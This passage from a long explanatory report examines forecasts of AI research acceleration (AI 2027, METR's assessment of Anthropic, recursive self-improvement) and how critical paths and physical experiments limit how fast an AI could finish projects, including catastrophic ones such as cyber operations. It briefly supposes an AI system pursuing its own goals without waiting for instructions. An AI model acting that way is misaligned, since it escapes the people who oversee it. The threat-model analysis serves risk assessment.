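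The two methods agreed so closely that it surprised them, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because both methods use the factor of 2.5, which came from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The speed-up of 250 came from the same survey. The median respondent thought that the best researchers' judgement about experiments would make progress 3.25 times as fast as the median researcher's. Two jumps of that size multiply to about ten, and ten times 25 is 250.

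Kokotajlo and Lifland used similar reasoning to estimate the human-only years for the second gap. They assumed that every doubling of total research effort brings the same improvement. Suppose the field has accumulated ten years' worth of effort when AI matches a median researcher at the company, and AI matches the best researcher five years later. Effort has then grown by a factor of 1.5. The jump to the next milestone is, by definition, twice as large, so effort must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years' worth to nearly 34, which takes about 19 years. If the first step had taken ten years instead of five, the next would take 60.

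### The shape of the curve

If a project would take people ten years, an AI system would finish it in two years at a constant speed-up of 5, or in 0.4 years at a constant 25. If the speed-up rises from 5 to 25 during the work, the project takes somewhere between those two times, depending on how the speed-up rises.

| How the speed-up rises | Calculation | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5 | 10 / 5 | 2 years |
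| Exponentially over the work done | (10 / 5) × (1 − 1/5) / ln 5 | 0.99 years |
| Linearly over the work done | 10 × ln 5 / (25 − 5) | 0.80 years |
| Linearly over calendar time | 10 / 15 | 0.67 years |
| Stays at 25 | 10 / 25 | 0.4 years |

When half the work is complete, the speed-up has reached 15 if it rises linearly over the work, but only 11 if it rises exponentially, because exponential growth is by equal percentages. A linear rise over calendar time finishes the work soonest. The speed-up reaches 15 halfway through the time, when only a third of the work is complete, so the other two-thirds is done at speed-ups above 15.

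Kokotajlo and Lifland describe their interpolation as exponential and "over time". If that means calendar time, the example takes 0.80 years, the same as with a linear rise over the work. But their published medians fit an exponential rise over the work. With that rise, 19 human-only years take 0.30 calendar years as the speed-up goes from 25 to 250, and 95 human-only years take 0.16 as it goes from 250 to 2,000. Both results match the published medians. An exponential rise over calendar time would have given 0.19 and 0.11.

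The three curves differ by a factor of about 1.5, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the human-only years. The starting speed matters more than the final one because most of the calendar time goes to the slow early part. In the exponential case, the first half of the work takes 69% of the time. Doubling the starting speed-up to 10 would shorten the project by 34%, while doubling the final one to 50 would shorten it by 21%.

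Improvement during the work doesn't matter much for a short task. Even in the AI 2027 forecast, the speed-up typically takes months to rise from 5x to 25x, so a two-day cyberattack would be over before the system had improved noticeably. A longer task would speed up only if a person or the system itself moved the work to improved versions as they appeared.

### Later versions of the model

In December 2025 the same group, AI Futures Project, replaced its forecast with the *AI Futures Model*, a single model of when AI will automate coding and what follows. It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier forecast had, largely because the group now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. In the model, AI first automates coding, then automates the judgement researchers use to choose experiments, and finally improves itself rapidly.

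一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports representative dates of May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and notes that the model includes limits on electricity, data centres and chips. The dates are three years and two months apart, compared with about a year in the original forecast. The comparison is rough because the starting milestones are defined differently, and subtracting one representative date from another does not give a forecast of the time between the milestones.

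The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved its dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone now meant the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The estimate relied on the trend in METR's time horizons until August 2026, when the AI Futures Project added company revenue and "uplift", the factor by which AI raises productivity. The uplift method tracks how far this factor exceeds 1. If AI makes work 1.2 times as productive, the excess is 0.2, and doubling it repeatedly takes uplift to 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6. In the full model, these doublings come faster as AI automates a larger share of coding. The resulting timelines were slightly shorter.

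In the 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland directly chose a value of 5 for the speed-up at the coding milestone. The August version instead calculates the speed-up from assumptions about automation, human labour and computing power, which the modellers still choose.

### Objections and replies

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that their speed-ups are largely judgement, and in a disclaimer added in December 2025 they wrote that there is too little evidence to forecast takeoff without it. That is a fair reason to rely on judgement, but their published intervals leave out part of the resulting uncertainty because the simulation varies the human-only years and holds the speed-ups fixed, which they list as a limitation. One of their methods gave a 90% interval of 8 to 139 for the superhuman AI researcher's speed-up. If the next milestone's speed-up stays ten times higher, the 19-year gap takes eleven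 months at the low end of that interval and under three weeks at the high end.

A second dispute is about how much automation can speed up research that also depends on chips and data. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* argues that, because of these other needs, automating 80% of an engineer's work would fall far short of a fivefold speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already addressed a version of this argument, in which research can't go more than ten times faster if a task taking 10% of researchers' time stays as slow as ever. They replied that AI could choose better experiments. If each experiment yields twice as much information, progress doubles even though the experiments take just as long to run.

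The reply's logic is correct, and it refutes the claim of a fixed ceiling. It gives less support to the initial fivefold speed-up, since the superhuman coder mostly carries out experiments that people have chosen. For the later milestones, the reply's strength depends on how much better than the best humans an AI could be at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the difference could be a thousandfold or more, but they have no measurements beyond the human range.

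Economists usually express this dispute through r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough research capacity to make the next one come sooner. If it is below 1, progress slows once other inputs stop growing. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median implies an r of about 4. They cite a later estimate of 1.2 by the researcher Tom Davidson, and an argument by Erdil and Barnett that r is near or below 1 after allowing for computing power and data. They respond to both that the usual measurements track how efficiently new methods match old results, and so miss abilities that the old methods could never have reached.

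Chan and colleagues use estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. With the average of the central values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today. This calculation starts from today's pace at full automation, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland have AI already working at 25 times the human-only pace by that point. It also leaves out limits on computing power. Chan and colleagues warn that the historical data may overstate r because computing power grew at the same time as research effort.

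Chan and colleagues object that training a leading model can take three months or more, while the AI 2027 forecast has a median of two months for the last gap between milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that in their scenario, developers generally keep improving an existing system after the first milestone, without retraining it from scratch.

Second Thoughts adds that people discover many problems only by using a system in the world. When the self-driving car company Waymo rented a car park beside two apartment buildings, its idle cars began honking at one another in the middle of the night, which nobody had foreseen. The AI 2027 scenario leaves little time for such discoveries. Its timelines model includes terms for unexpected delays, but Second Thoughts doubts that anyone knows whether they are large enough.

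By 2026 critics could also compare the scenario with events. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the project's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what AI 2027 predicted for that point, though benchmark scores and data-centre construction were much closer to the predictions. An apparent member of the project replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is evidence that customers find the systems useful, but only indirect evidence of how fast those systems improve their successors.

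### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. METR published an outside assessment on 5 November, after eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

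The two findings differ less than they appear to. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi compares METR's result with Anthropic's published estimates of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's number is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. An interval starting at 1.5 is also compatible with a true rate below two.

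METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. On a simple reading, 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 means that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This is well below the factor of 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to a superhuman coder, but METR found that people still directed the research and used AI mostly as an assistant.

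Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported with an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still waits for experiments and for colleagues' decisions, so the company would speed up by less. Kokotajlo and Lifland made the same adjustment when they turned a hundredfold gain in coding into a fivefold gain in research.

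Outsiders cannot check much of the METR assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say by how much. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow.

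A twofold acceleration also does not necessarily sustain itself. *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham and others, July 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as the point where AI can speed up progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues cite that work for the judgement that AI had not yet reached this point but that newer systems were probably approaching it. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

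The AI Futures Project revised its forecast five days after METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, recounts that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of METR's findings. The project calculated that, if METR was right, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the original AI 2027 scenario. The change in the median therefore came largely from a single estimate with an interval of 1.3 to 3, and the forecasters could not see most of the evidence behind it. thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below one half.

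## Steps that must wait

The calculations so far, for both fixed and rising speeds, assume that the system always has something to work on. In most projects, some steps can't begin until others have finished, and some, such as growing cells, take a set time however clever or fast the people or machines in charge are. Extra copies of the system help only where steps can run in parallel.

### The longest chain

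Suppose a publisher wants to produce the manual from the earlier example in a second language, this time with new diagrams and a printed edition. The project has five steps.

| Step | Has to wait for | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the vocabulary | nothing | 2 |
| Translate the text | vocabulary | 10 |
| Redraw the diagrams | vocabulary | 10 |
| Typeset | text and diagrams | 3 |
| Print | typesetting | 5 |

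The steps add up to 30 days of work, but the manual is ready after 20 because the translator and the illustrator work at the same time. Planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, and its length is the shortest time in which the project can finish. *A Counterexample to the Forward Recursion in Fuzzy Critical Path Analysis* (2016) states this in general form.

If an AI system translates the text ten times as fast, the manual still takes 20 days, because the typesetter has to wait for the diagrams. If the system does all the desk work ten times as fast but the printing takes as long as before, the manual takes 6.5 days. If the desk work took no time at all, the manual would still take the five days needed for printing.

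Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, describes the same limit using Amdahl's law, a 1967 formula about parallel computers. If a share p of a job divides perfectly among N processors and the rest doesn't divide at all, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

However large N becomes, the speed-up stays below 1 / (1 − p). Printing takes a quarter of the manual's 20 days, so p is 0.75 and the speed-up stays below 4. N can also be how many times faster the desk work goes, and a value of 10 gives a speed-up of 3.1.

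Liang focuses mainly on a different indivisible part, the human judgement needed to direct AI agents and check their results. That limit applies to tasks that people direct, and Liang's model doesn't cover a system that pursues its own goals, which wouldn't have to wait for instructions. Physical steps slow down both kinds of project, and Liang treats them as an additional delay. For example, an AI might design a perfect drug in seconds, but the clinical trials would still take years.

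The longest chain also limits how many copies can be useful. If a project has a workload of 10,000 hours and its longest chain is 500 hours, 20 copies could in principle finish everything in 500 hours, and adding more would not shorten that time. A higher speed factor would still help, because a system that thinks twice as fast finishes a 500-hour chain of thinking in 250 hours.

### Simulating a project

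The manual's schedule treats every duration as known. For a project that nobody has carried out, a modeller can treat the durations as uncertain and run a Monte Carlo simulation. Naldi and Flamini (2017) describe the usual procedure in *Project Makespan Estimation*. In each run, the computer draws a duration for every step, works out when each step can start given the steps that must finish first, and records the total time of the chain of steps that takes the most time.

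Say that the translation and the diagrams each take either 5 or 15 days, with equal chance, and the other steps take as long as before. In one run the computer might draw 15 days for the translation and 5 for the diagrams. The vocabulary is ready on day 2, the diagrams on day 7 and the text on day 17. Typesetting starts only then and ends on day 20, and the printer finishes on day 25. The computer records 25 and draws again. With only two uncertain steps, there are four equally likely outcomes:

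| Translation | Diagrams | Both finished after | Manual ready on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 15 |
| 5 days | 15 days | 15 days | 25 |
| 15 days | 5 days | 15 days | 25 |
| 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 25 |
| Average: 10 | Average: 10 | Average: 12.5 | Average: 22.5 |

If a planner schedules each step at its average of 10 days, and so expects the manual on day 20, it will be late three times out of four. The typesetter always has to wait for the slower of the two earlier steps, so the average wait is 12.5 days, even though each of those steps averages 10. With three such steps the average wait is 13.75 days, and with ten it is almost 15, because all ten finish early only once in 1,024 runs.

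The result also holds if the durations of the two steps follow the bell-shaped normal distribution instead of taking one of two possible values. This case has an exact formula, which *Robust Local Search for Solving RCPSP/max with Durational Uncertainty* (2014) uses in a scheduling method. With the same average and spread as in the example, the formula gives 12.8 days.

A schedule built from average durations can therefore underestimate the true average finishing time but never overestimate it. The size of the error depends on the project. Naldi and Flamini cite a comparison on networks of 135 steps in which PERT, a traditional planning method that relies on average durations, misestimated the expected finishing time by an average of 24%.

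Planners accept this because the exact answer is hard to get. According to *Unbiased estimates for gradients of stochastic network performance measures* (2012), it is usually very difficult or impossible to derive the expected finishing time with algebra, even for a simple network. In the 1960s, a simulation-based estimate for a 200-step project took 10,000 runs and up to 20 minutes of computing. Naldi and Flamini estimate that a good laptop is about two million times as powerful as the computer used then, so computing is no longer the obstacle. Choosing sensible distributions for the durations is much harder. They suggest relying heavily on records of similar projects, but hardly any exist for catastrophic tasks.

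The same effect makes the labour model's times too short when it uses very many copies. If 30,000 copies share 10,000 hours of work, each piece takes 20 minutes on average, but if the pieces vary, the project has to wait for the slowest. Suppose their times follow an exponential distribution, in which most pieces finish quickly and a few take several times the average. The slowest piece would then take about 3.6 hours, eleven times the project length given by the formula. Idle copies could reduce the delay by taking over parts of the unfinished pieces, provided that these can be divided again.

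These figures assume that the durations are independent. Copies of one AI system probably have the same weaknesses, so if one copy takes unexpectedly long on its piece, others are likely to as well. In the extreme case, where the translation and the diagrams are always both quick or both slow, the average wait falls back to 10 days. A simulation can include such links if the modeller knows how strong they are.

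### Larger projects

A project with ten times as much work need not have a critical path (its longest chain of dependent steps) ten times as long, because much of the extra work can be done in parallel. Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2022), in *Activity networks determine project performance*, examined 323 schedules from 77 construction projects, with between 100 and 16,000 steps per schedule. The share of steps on the critical path fell roughly in proportion to the total number of steps raised to the power −0.79. The number of critical steps therefore grew roughly with the power 0.21, so a schedule with 100 times as many steps had only about 2.6 times as many critical steps.

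*Deduction of the Bromilow's time-cost model* (2024) explains that the duration of projects grows more slowly than their cost because every step adds to the cost, but only steps on the critical path add to the duration.

The published estimates for past cyber operations run from 5,000 to 320,000 hours, a factor of 64. If the number of steps rises in proportion to the hours, and the relationship from construction holds, the longest chains of dependent steps would differ by a factor of only 2.4. The dispute about workload would then matter much less for a system with plenty of copies.

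That figure is probably too low. Vazquez and colleagues also modeled how schedules grow, and in their model the power for real construction projects should be no stronger than about −0.5. With that value, the chains would differ by a factor of eight. A planner can also turn one step into five by describing it in more detail, which makes the project look larger without adding any work. Nobody has shown that the numbers from building sites also apply to cyber operations or laboratories.

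The construction data also show that shortening or protecting the planned critical path isn't enough to prevent delays. Vazquez and colleagues found no significant link between the expected risk along that path and the number of steps that ran seriously late. Delays spread through the whole network once the chance that a late step would hold up the next one exceeded a threshold. Below the threshold, fewer than 1% of steps were late enough to delay the project, while above it the share reached 15% in some projects. Large projects have many chains of steps nearly as long as the longest, and a modest delay can make any of them the new critical path.

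### Time that cannot be compressed

A chain of pure thinking gets shorter as the system gets faster. Physical steps may not. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, separate the two with a simple formula:

total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

Non-compressible time is the part of a project that depends on natural processes, such as the growth of cells or the development of an animal. The formula is applied to an invented three-year project, about the length of a doctorate. The project has 24 months of cognitive work, such as reading, planning and analysis, and 12 months of physical work in the laboratory. Three of the physical months are non-compressible.

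Hebenstreit and colleagues consider two levels of AI. The lower level, which they think current systems can reach as they spread through research, does both kinds of work twice as fast. The higher level is a future system that does cognitive work 100 times as fast and physical work 25 times as fast, with little or no supervision. Combining the levels gives the following durations in months:

| | Physical work unaided | Physical work 2 times as fast | Physical work 25 times as fast |
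|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work unaided | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

If only the cognitive work goes a hundred times as fast, its 24 months shrink to about a week, but the 12 months of laboratory work remain. The whole project then takes 12.2 months, which is only about three times as fast. If the nine compressible months of laboratory work also go ten times as fast, they take 0.9 months and the total falls to 4.1 months. With the paper's factor of 25, the total is 3.6 months, and no factor can bring it below the three months of laboratory work that can't be compressed.

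The three fixed months make up 8% of the original project and 83% of the fastest version. The length of that wait is therefore the most important number in the example for estimating how quickly a very capable system could finish. Speeding up the cognitive work 1,000 times instead of 100 would save another week. If the wait were six months instead of three, the fastest version would take about 6.5 months instead of 3.6. Hebenstreit and colleagues chose three months purely as an illustration. A serious estimate for a particular task would need someone who knows the processes involved to say how long each one takes.

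The formula also assumes that all steps happen one after another. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that real teams do some steps in parallel and that real projects have idle periods, but they think these two effects roughly cancel out. That may be reasonable for an ordinary project, but there is no particular reason for it to hold at 100 times the speed. An AI system might eliminate most of the idle time but still have to wait on natural processes. The total time would then depend on whether those waits overlap, which the formula doesn't represent.

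### Where the factors come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues took their acceleration factors from a search of recent literature, which found 20 figures in 16 publications. Most fell into two groups, one below 3 and the other above 10 for physical work and above 50 for cognitive work. The team used 2 for the low group and, for the high group, 25 for physical work and 100 for cognitive work. They describe these choices as deliberately cautious.

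The high speedup figures for cognitive work come from narrow tasks. One AI system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in eight minutes each, a job that human editors said took them 10 to 40 hours. Speedups for whole projects are far lower. A company using AI to look for a lung-disease drug took 18 months to find a candidate ready for preclinical work. This usually takes at least five to six years, so the company was between three and four times as fast. The operator of an automated laboratory claimed to produce publishable data 90 times as fast, in 24 hours instead of three months, but by its own figures the time to publication only halved, from almost two years to one.

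Several of the physical figures measure how much work a laboratory completes rather than how long one experiment takes. In one study, a robot completed 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. A person would have needed about half a day for each, so Hebenstreit and colleagues count this as a speed-up of about 40 times. But the robot handled 16 samples at once, and if it always had 16 in progress, each experiment took about four and a half hours, much the same as the person's half day. The robot was faster overall because it worked on many samples at once and ran through the night.

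A speed-up of this kind shortens a project of 688 independent experiments, but it saves little time beyond the idle nights in a project of 20 experiments that each depend on the previous result. Hebenstreit and colleagues warn about this difference between speed and throughput (the number of results per day), but their formula divides the duration of all the compressible laboratory work by 25. If the true factor for a chain of dependent experiments were 2, the fastest project would take 7.7 months instead of 3.6.

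They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to judge the factors against projects the researchers had led. Those projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the invented one, with a similar share of cognitive work. Seven of the eight thought a 25-fold speed-up of experiments was too high, and all seven who answered thought the same about a hundredfold speed-up of experimental design. One mentioned a study that had to take at least three months because it measured an effect three months after a treatment. The researchers were more open to large speed-ups in paperwork, although opinions were split.

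Eight people is a small sample, and experts can underestimate changes in their own field. The researchers' projects also included steps that a project with a different purpose wouldn't need, and publication was among the most time-consuming. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. A modeller who uses academic projects as the human baseline should leave out the steps needed only for journal publication.

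### A laboratory trial

Most of the evidence above describes specialists and purpose-built machines. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice helps beginners do physical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks whose skills have both beneficial and harmful uses.

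The main measure was how many people completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four.

So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates is 0.24 to 2.62. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, and the trial's designers had expected even higher rates. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

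Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of all five tasks, using a method they chose after the trial. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind is 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true ratio is above 1. This estimate is more informative than nine completions, but less reliable than a test planned in advance.

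In the trial, the AI group succeeded at one of the five tasks about six days earlier on average. Times did not differ significantly for the other tasks or for the core sequence. The AI group got further in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers monitored, though not in every final result. They also made their first requests for materials sooner, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. The AI's advice seems to have shortened the time before the physical work began more than the work itself.

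The trial mainly tested whether novices working with their own hands succeeded, so it doesn't measure the physical acceleration factor. It also doesn't show what a specialist with AI could do, or an AI system in control of robots. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some tasks, so a novice starting from nothing would have had a harder time. But 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work, and more practised users might have got more help from them.

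The models are also out of date. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that leading systems could do. The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 high scores on written biology tests did not translate into a large advantage in the lab, but it is weak evidence about late 2026.

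### The case for faster physical work

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI could bring about a century of technological progress within a decade. Forethought accepts that the need for physical labour, equipment and experiments that must be done in sequence would slow progress, but doubts that it would do so enough to prevent this.

The argument starts from the premise that technology as a whole doesn't advance at the pace of its slowest field. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology need few or no physical experiments, so they could advance quickly even if particle physics made no progress. Fields that depend on experiments could still develop theory and learn more from existing data. In some of them, including materials science and robotics, good simulations could often replace physical tests.

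Forethought then considers what would happen if thinking became almost free while experiments stayed expensive. It would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. There would also be strong reasons to buy more equipment and run more experiments at the same time. People could run the extra experiments at first, perhaps with AI scientists managing them, and robots could take over later. AI researchers would also have advantages that no person has, such as expertise in many fields at once.

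Forethought estimates the effect of physical limits with an economic formula in which research depends 70% on cognitive labour and 30% on physical labour and equipment. If physical labour and equipment don't grow, making progress ten times as fast takes about 80 times as much cognitive labour, compared with about 22 times without the physical limit. Forethought expects AI research effort to grow at least ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, so the difference between 22 and 80 hardly matters.

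That conclusion depends on the form of the equation. In Forethought's equation, enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment, while in the one from Hebenstreit and colleagues, no amount of thinking can remove the last three months. Forethought's seems better suited to a whole economy over ten years, where researchers can replace a slow method with a quicker one or work on something else. The other is better suited to one project with a settled method.

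Forethought also tries a version in which researchers do the easily divided work first and eventually can only wait for experiments that must run one after another. Ten million times as much research effort then raises the rate of progress only 13-fold. That is still above the tenfold increase Forethought is looking for, but this version leaves out the fact that new ideas tend to get harder to find. Forethought concedes that the case is no longer clear when that tendency is included.

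For a single task, it matters whether a change produces more results or shortens the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another. Suppose an engineer wants to know at which of 64 temperature settings a glue starts to fail. Each test takes a week and shows whether the limit lies above or below the setting tested. Running one test at a time, the engineer can halve the range each week, so the job takes six tests over six weeks. Running seven tests at once cuts the range to an eighth each week, so the job takes 14 tests over two weeks. Running 63 tests at once takes one week.

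Parallel experiments can shorten a chain, but they require many more tests. Replacing six rounds with one takes 63 tests, while replacing 20 rounds with one would take over a million. They also work only if the engineer can list the possibilities beforehand. If the second experiment needs the material that the first one produces, the two can't start on the same day, however many laboratories are available. Running tests in parallel also doesn't shorten the week that each test takes.

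The table applies the same distinction to the other proposals.

| Change | Effect on throughput | Effect on the longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| Automated laboratory | Large | Shortens the handling and removes idle nights, but leaves natural processes as they are |
| Parallel experiments | Large | Shortens it only where experiments don't need each other's results |
| More equipment | Large | Shortens it only if steps were queuing for equipment |
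| Better-designed experiments | More knowledge from each one | Shortens it if fewer rounds are enough |
| Simulation or existing data | Large | Removes a physical step if the answer is reliable enough to need no test |
| A route with fewer physical steps | May be none | Shortens it directly |

Building the extra equipment also takes time. Forethought says an advanced factory usually takes one to three years to build, and an exceptionally quick one takes ten months. A project that had to build its own automated laboratories would add that construction to its longest chain of sequential steps, and might lose more time than it saved. Using existing equipment avoids this delay, so anyone estimating physical acceleration should state how much automation they assume at the start.

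Simulation could remove some waits altogether. Hebenstreit and colleagues left it out of their model because they considered it too hard to predict, but they say that replacing laboratory experiments with simulated ones could reduce the three-month constraint. A wait may also depend on the method used. In one study they reviewed, an automated system cut a heating step for new materials to ten minutes, from two to six hours. Growth and development in living things are harder to replace in this way, and researchers still struggle to predict how cells behave. Relying on a simulation that nobody has checked against physical results may also send the project in the wrong direction, so at least some physical tests would probably still be needed.

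Forethought's point about fields that need few experiments is relevant if several tasks would lead to the same outcome, because whoever is pursuing that outcome can choose the task with the fewest physical steps. The point doesn't apply directly to a single task, because rapid progress in mathematics won't finish a project that is waiting for a laboratory result.

Uncertainty then shortens the expected time, the opposite of its effect in the example of the manual. Suppose two routes lead to the same result, each takes 5 or 15 months with equal chance, and a system has the resources to pursue both at once. It needs only one to succeed, so it finishes after 7.5 months on average, although each route alone averages 10. A model of a single route will therefore overestimate the time unless that route is the quickest available or the system can't pursue the others.

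## Simulating a more capable agent against a less capable one

A planner can schedule a project only if somebody knows which steps it needs. When nobody has done a project before, much of the time goes into ideas that don't work. Luuk, who works on machine learning at Pfizer, simulated this trial and error in a November 2026 preprint. An agent tests ideas one at a time from a large set in which only a few help. Agents of different ability get the same ideas, and the simulation measures how long each agent takes to make every improvement within its reach.

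Luuk defines intelligence narrowly, to exclude what a system has read or is allowed to do. Two systems start with the same accessible knowledge and computing budget, and each submits a ranked list of hypotheses for testing. The more intelligent system is the one whose hypotheses pass more often on average, with extra weight for those near the top of the list. A system that does better because it has read more has an advantage in knowledge, and one that does better because it has more tools or permissions has an advantage in what Luuk calls control.

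### The simulated world

The simulated world contains 100 real hypotheses, each of which the agent can adopt or leave alone. Adopting one changes an overall score by an amount that depends on which of certain other hypotheses the agent has adopted, just as salt improves a soup unless the cook has already added soy sauce. The program draws these effects at random, and each hypothesis interacts with two, four or six others, depending on the scenario. The agent can usually reach the best combination by making one improvement after another when there are few interactions, but when there are many, it can get stuck with a mediocre combination that no single change improves.

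The agent can't test some hypotheses until it has confirmed certain others. Luuk gives the example of Archimedes, who could not have discovered relativity however brilliant he was, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and centuries of observations.

Most scenarios also include 300 or 900 distractors, which are hypotheses that never change the score. They represent the many ideas in real research that produce no progress.

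A test takes one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones, which represent work such as laboratory experiments. The time is the same whoever runs the test and whether or not it succeeds. Two scenarios have approval gates on the ten hypotheses that the most other hypotheses depend on. Testing a gated hypothesis takes 20 units in the digital scenario and 500 in the physical one. The extra time represents, for example, a second person's sign-off or a compulsory waiting period.

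### What the agent does

The agent repeats four steps:

1. It lists the hypotheses that it has not yet tested and whose prerequisites it has confirmed, together with the remaining distractors.
2. It chooses one. With probability b it takes the hypothesis that would raise the score most, and otherwise it picks one at random. If there are gates, it looks for the largest gain per unit of time, so it tends to leave gated hypotheses until later.
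3. It spends the time that the test takes.
4. If the score rises, the agent adopts the hypothesis, which may make others available. If not, it crosses the hypothesis off and never tests it again.

The run ends when the agent has no real hypothesis left that it can test. Luuk counts the time up to the last improvement as the completion time.

The simulation represents an agent's intelligence as a probability, b. An agent with b at 0 chooses blindly, and one with b at 1 always makes the best available choice. When an agent is due to choose well, the program looks up the true answer, so the agent doesn't reason at all. Looking up answers sets the agents' ability exactly, but the simulation can't show how an agent would come to choose so well.

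The agent never returns to a failed hypothesis, so it can never reach anything that depends on it. This is probably a major reason the agents confirm only 9 to 12 hypotheses in an average run, even in scenarios that start with 90 unconfirmed.

### Why the advantage has a ceiling

Suppose that a share r of the hypotheses in the pool would raise the score. With probability b the agent makes the best choice, which always succeeds as long as the pool contains something productive. With probability 1 − b it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

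b + (1 − b) × r

In a pool of 200 hypotheses with 10 productive ones, r is 0.05. An agent with b at 0.9 has a 0.905 chance of success on each test, so it needs 1.1 tests on average per success. An agent with b at 0.1 has a 0.145 chance and needs 6.9 tests, 6.2 times as many. For a fixed pool, this ratio is the intelligence multiplier, which is the weaker agent's mean time divided by the stronger agent's.

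| Productive share r | Chance of success, b = 0.9 | Chance of success, b = 0.1 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.145 | 6.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.109 | 8.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.9001 | 0.1009 | 8.9 |
| Close to 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

As productive hypotheses become rarer, random picks contribute less and the multiplier approaches b_high / b_low, which is 9 for these two agents. A harder problem can't raise it above 9, because the weaker agent still makes the best choice one time in ten, however large the pool.

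In the simulation the pool changes as the agents work through it, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but a slightly looser limit does. The weaker agent needs at most ten tests per success on average, and any agent needs at least one. If both need the same number of successes and every test takes equally long, the ratio can't exceed ten.

### The six scenarios

Luuk compared five agents with different values of b: 0.0009 ("random"), 0.009 ("naive"), 0.1 ("regular"), 0.9 ("superintelligent") and 1 ("oracle"). Each agent went through each of six scenarios 100 times, for a total of 3,000 runs. All five faced the same world within each replication. The table gives the mean completion times for the regular and superintelligent agents.

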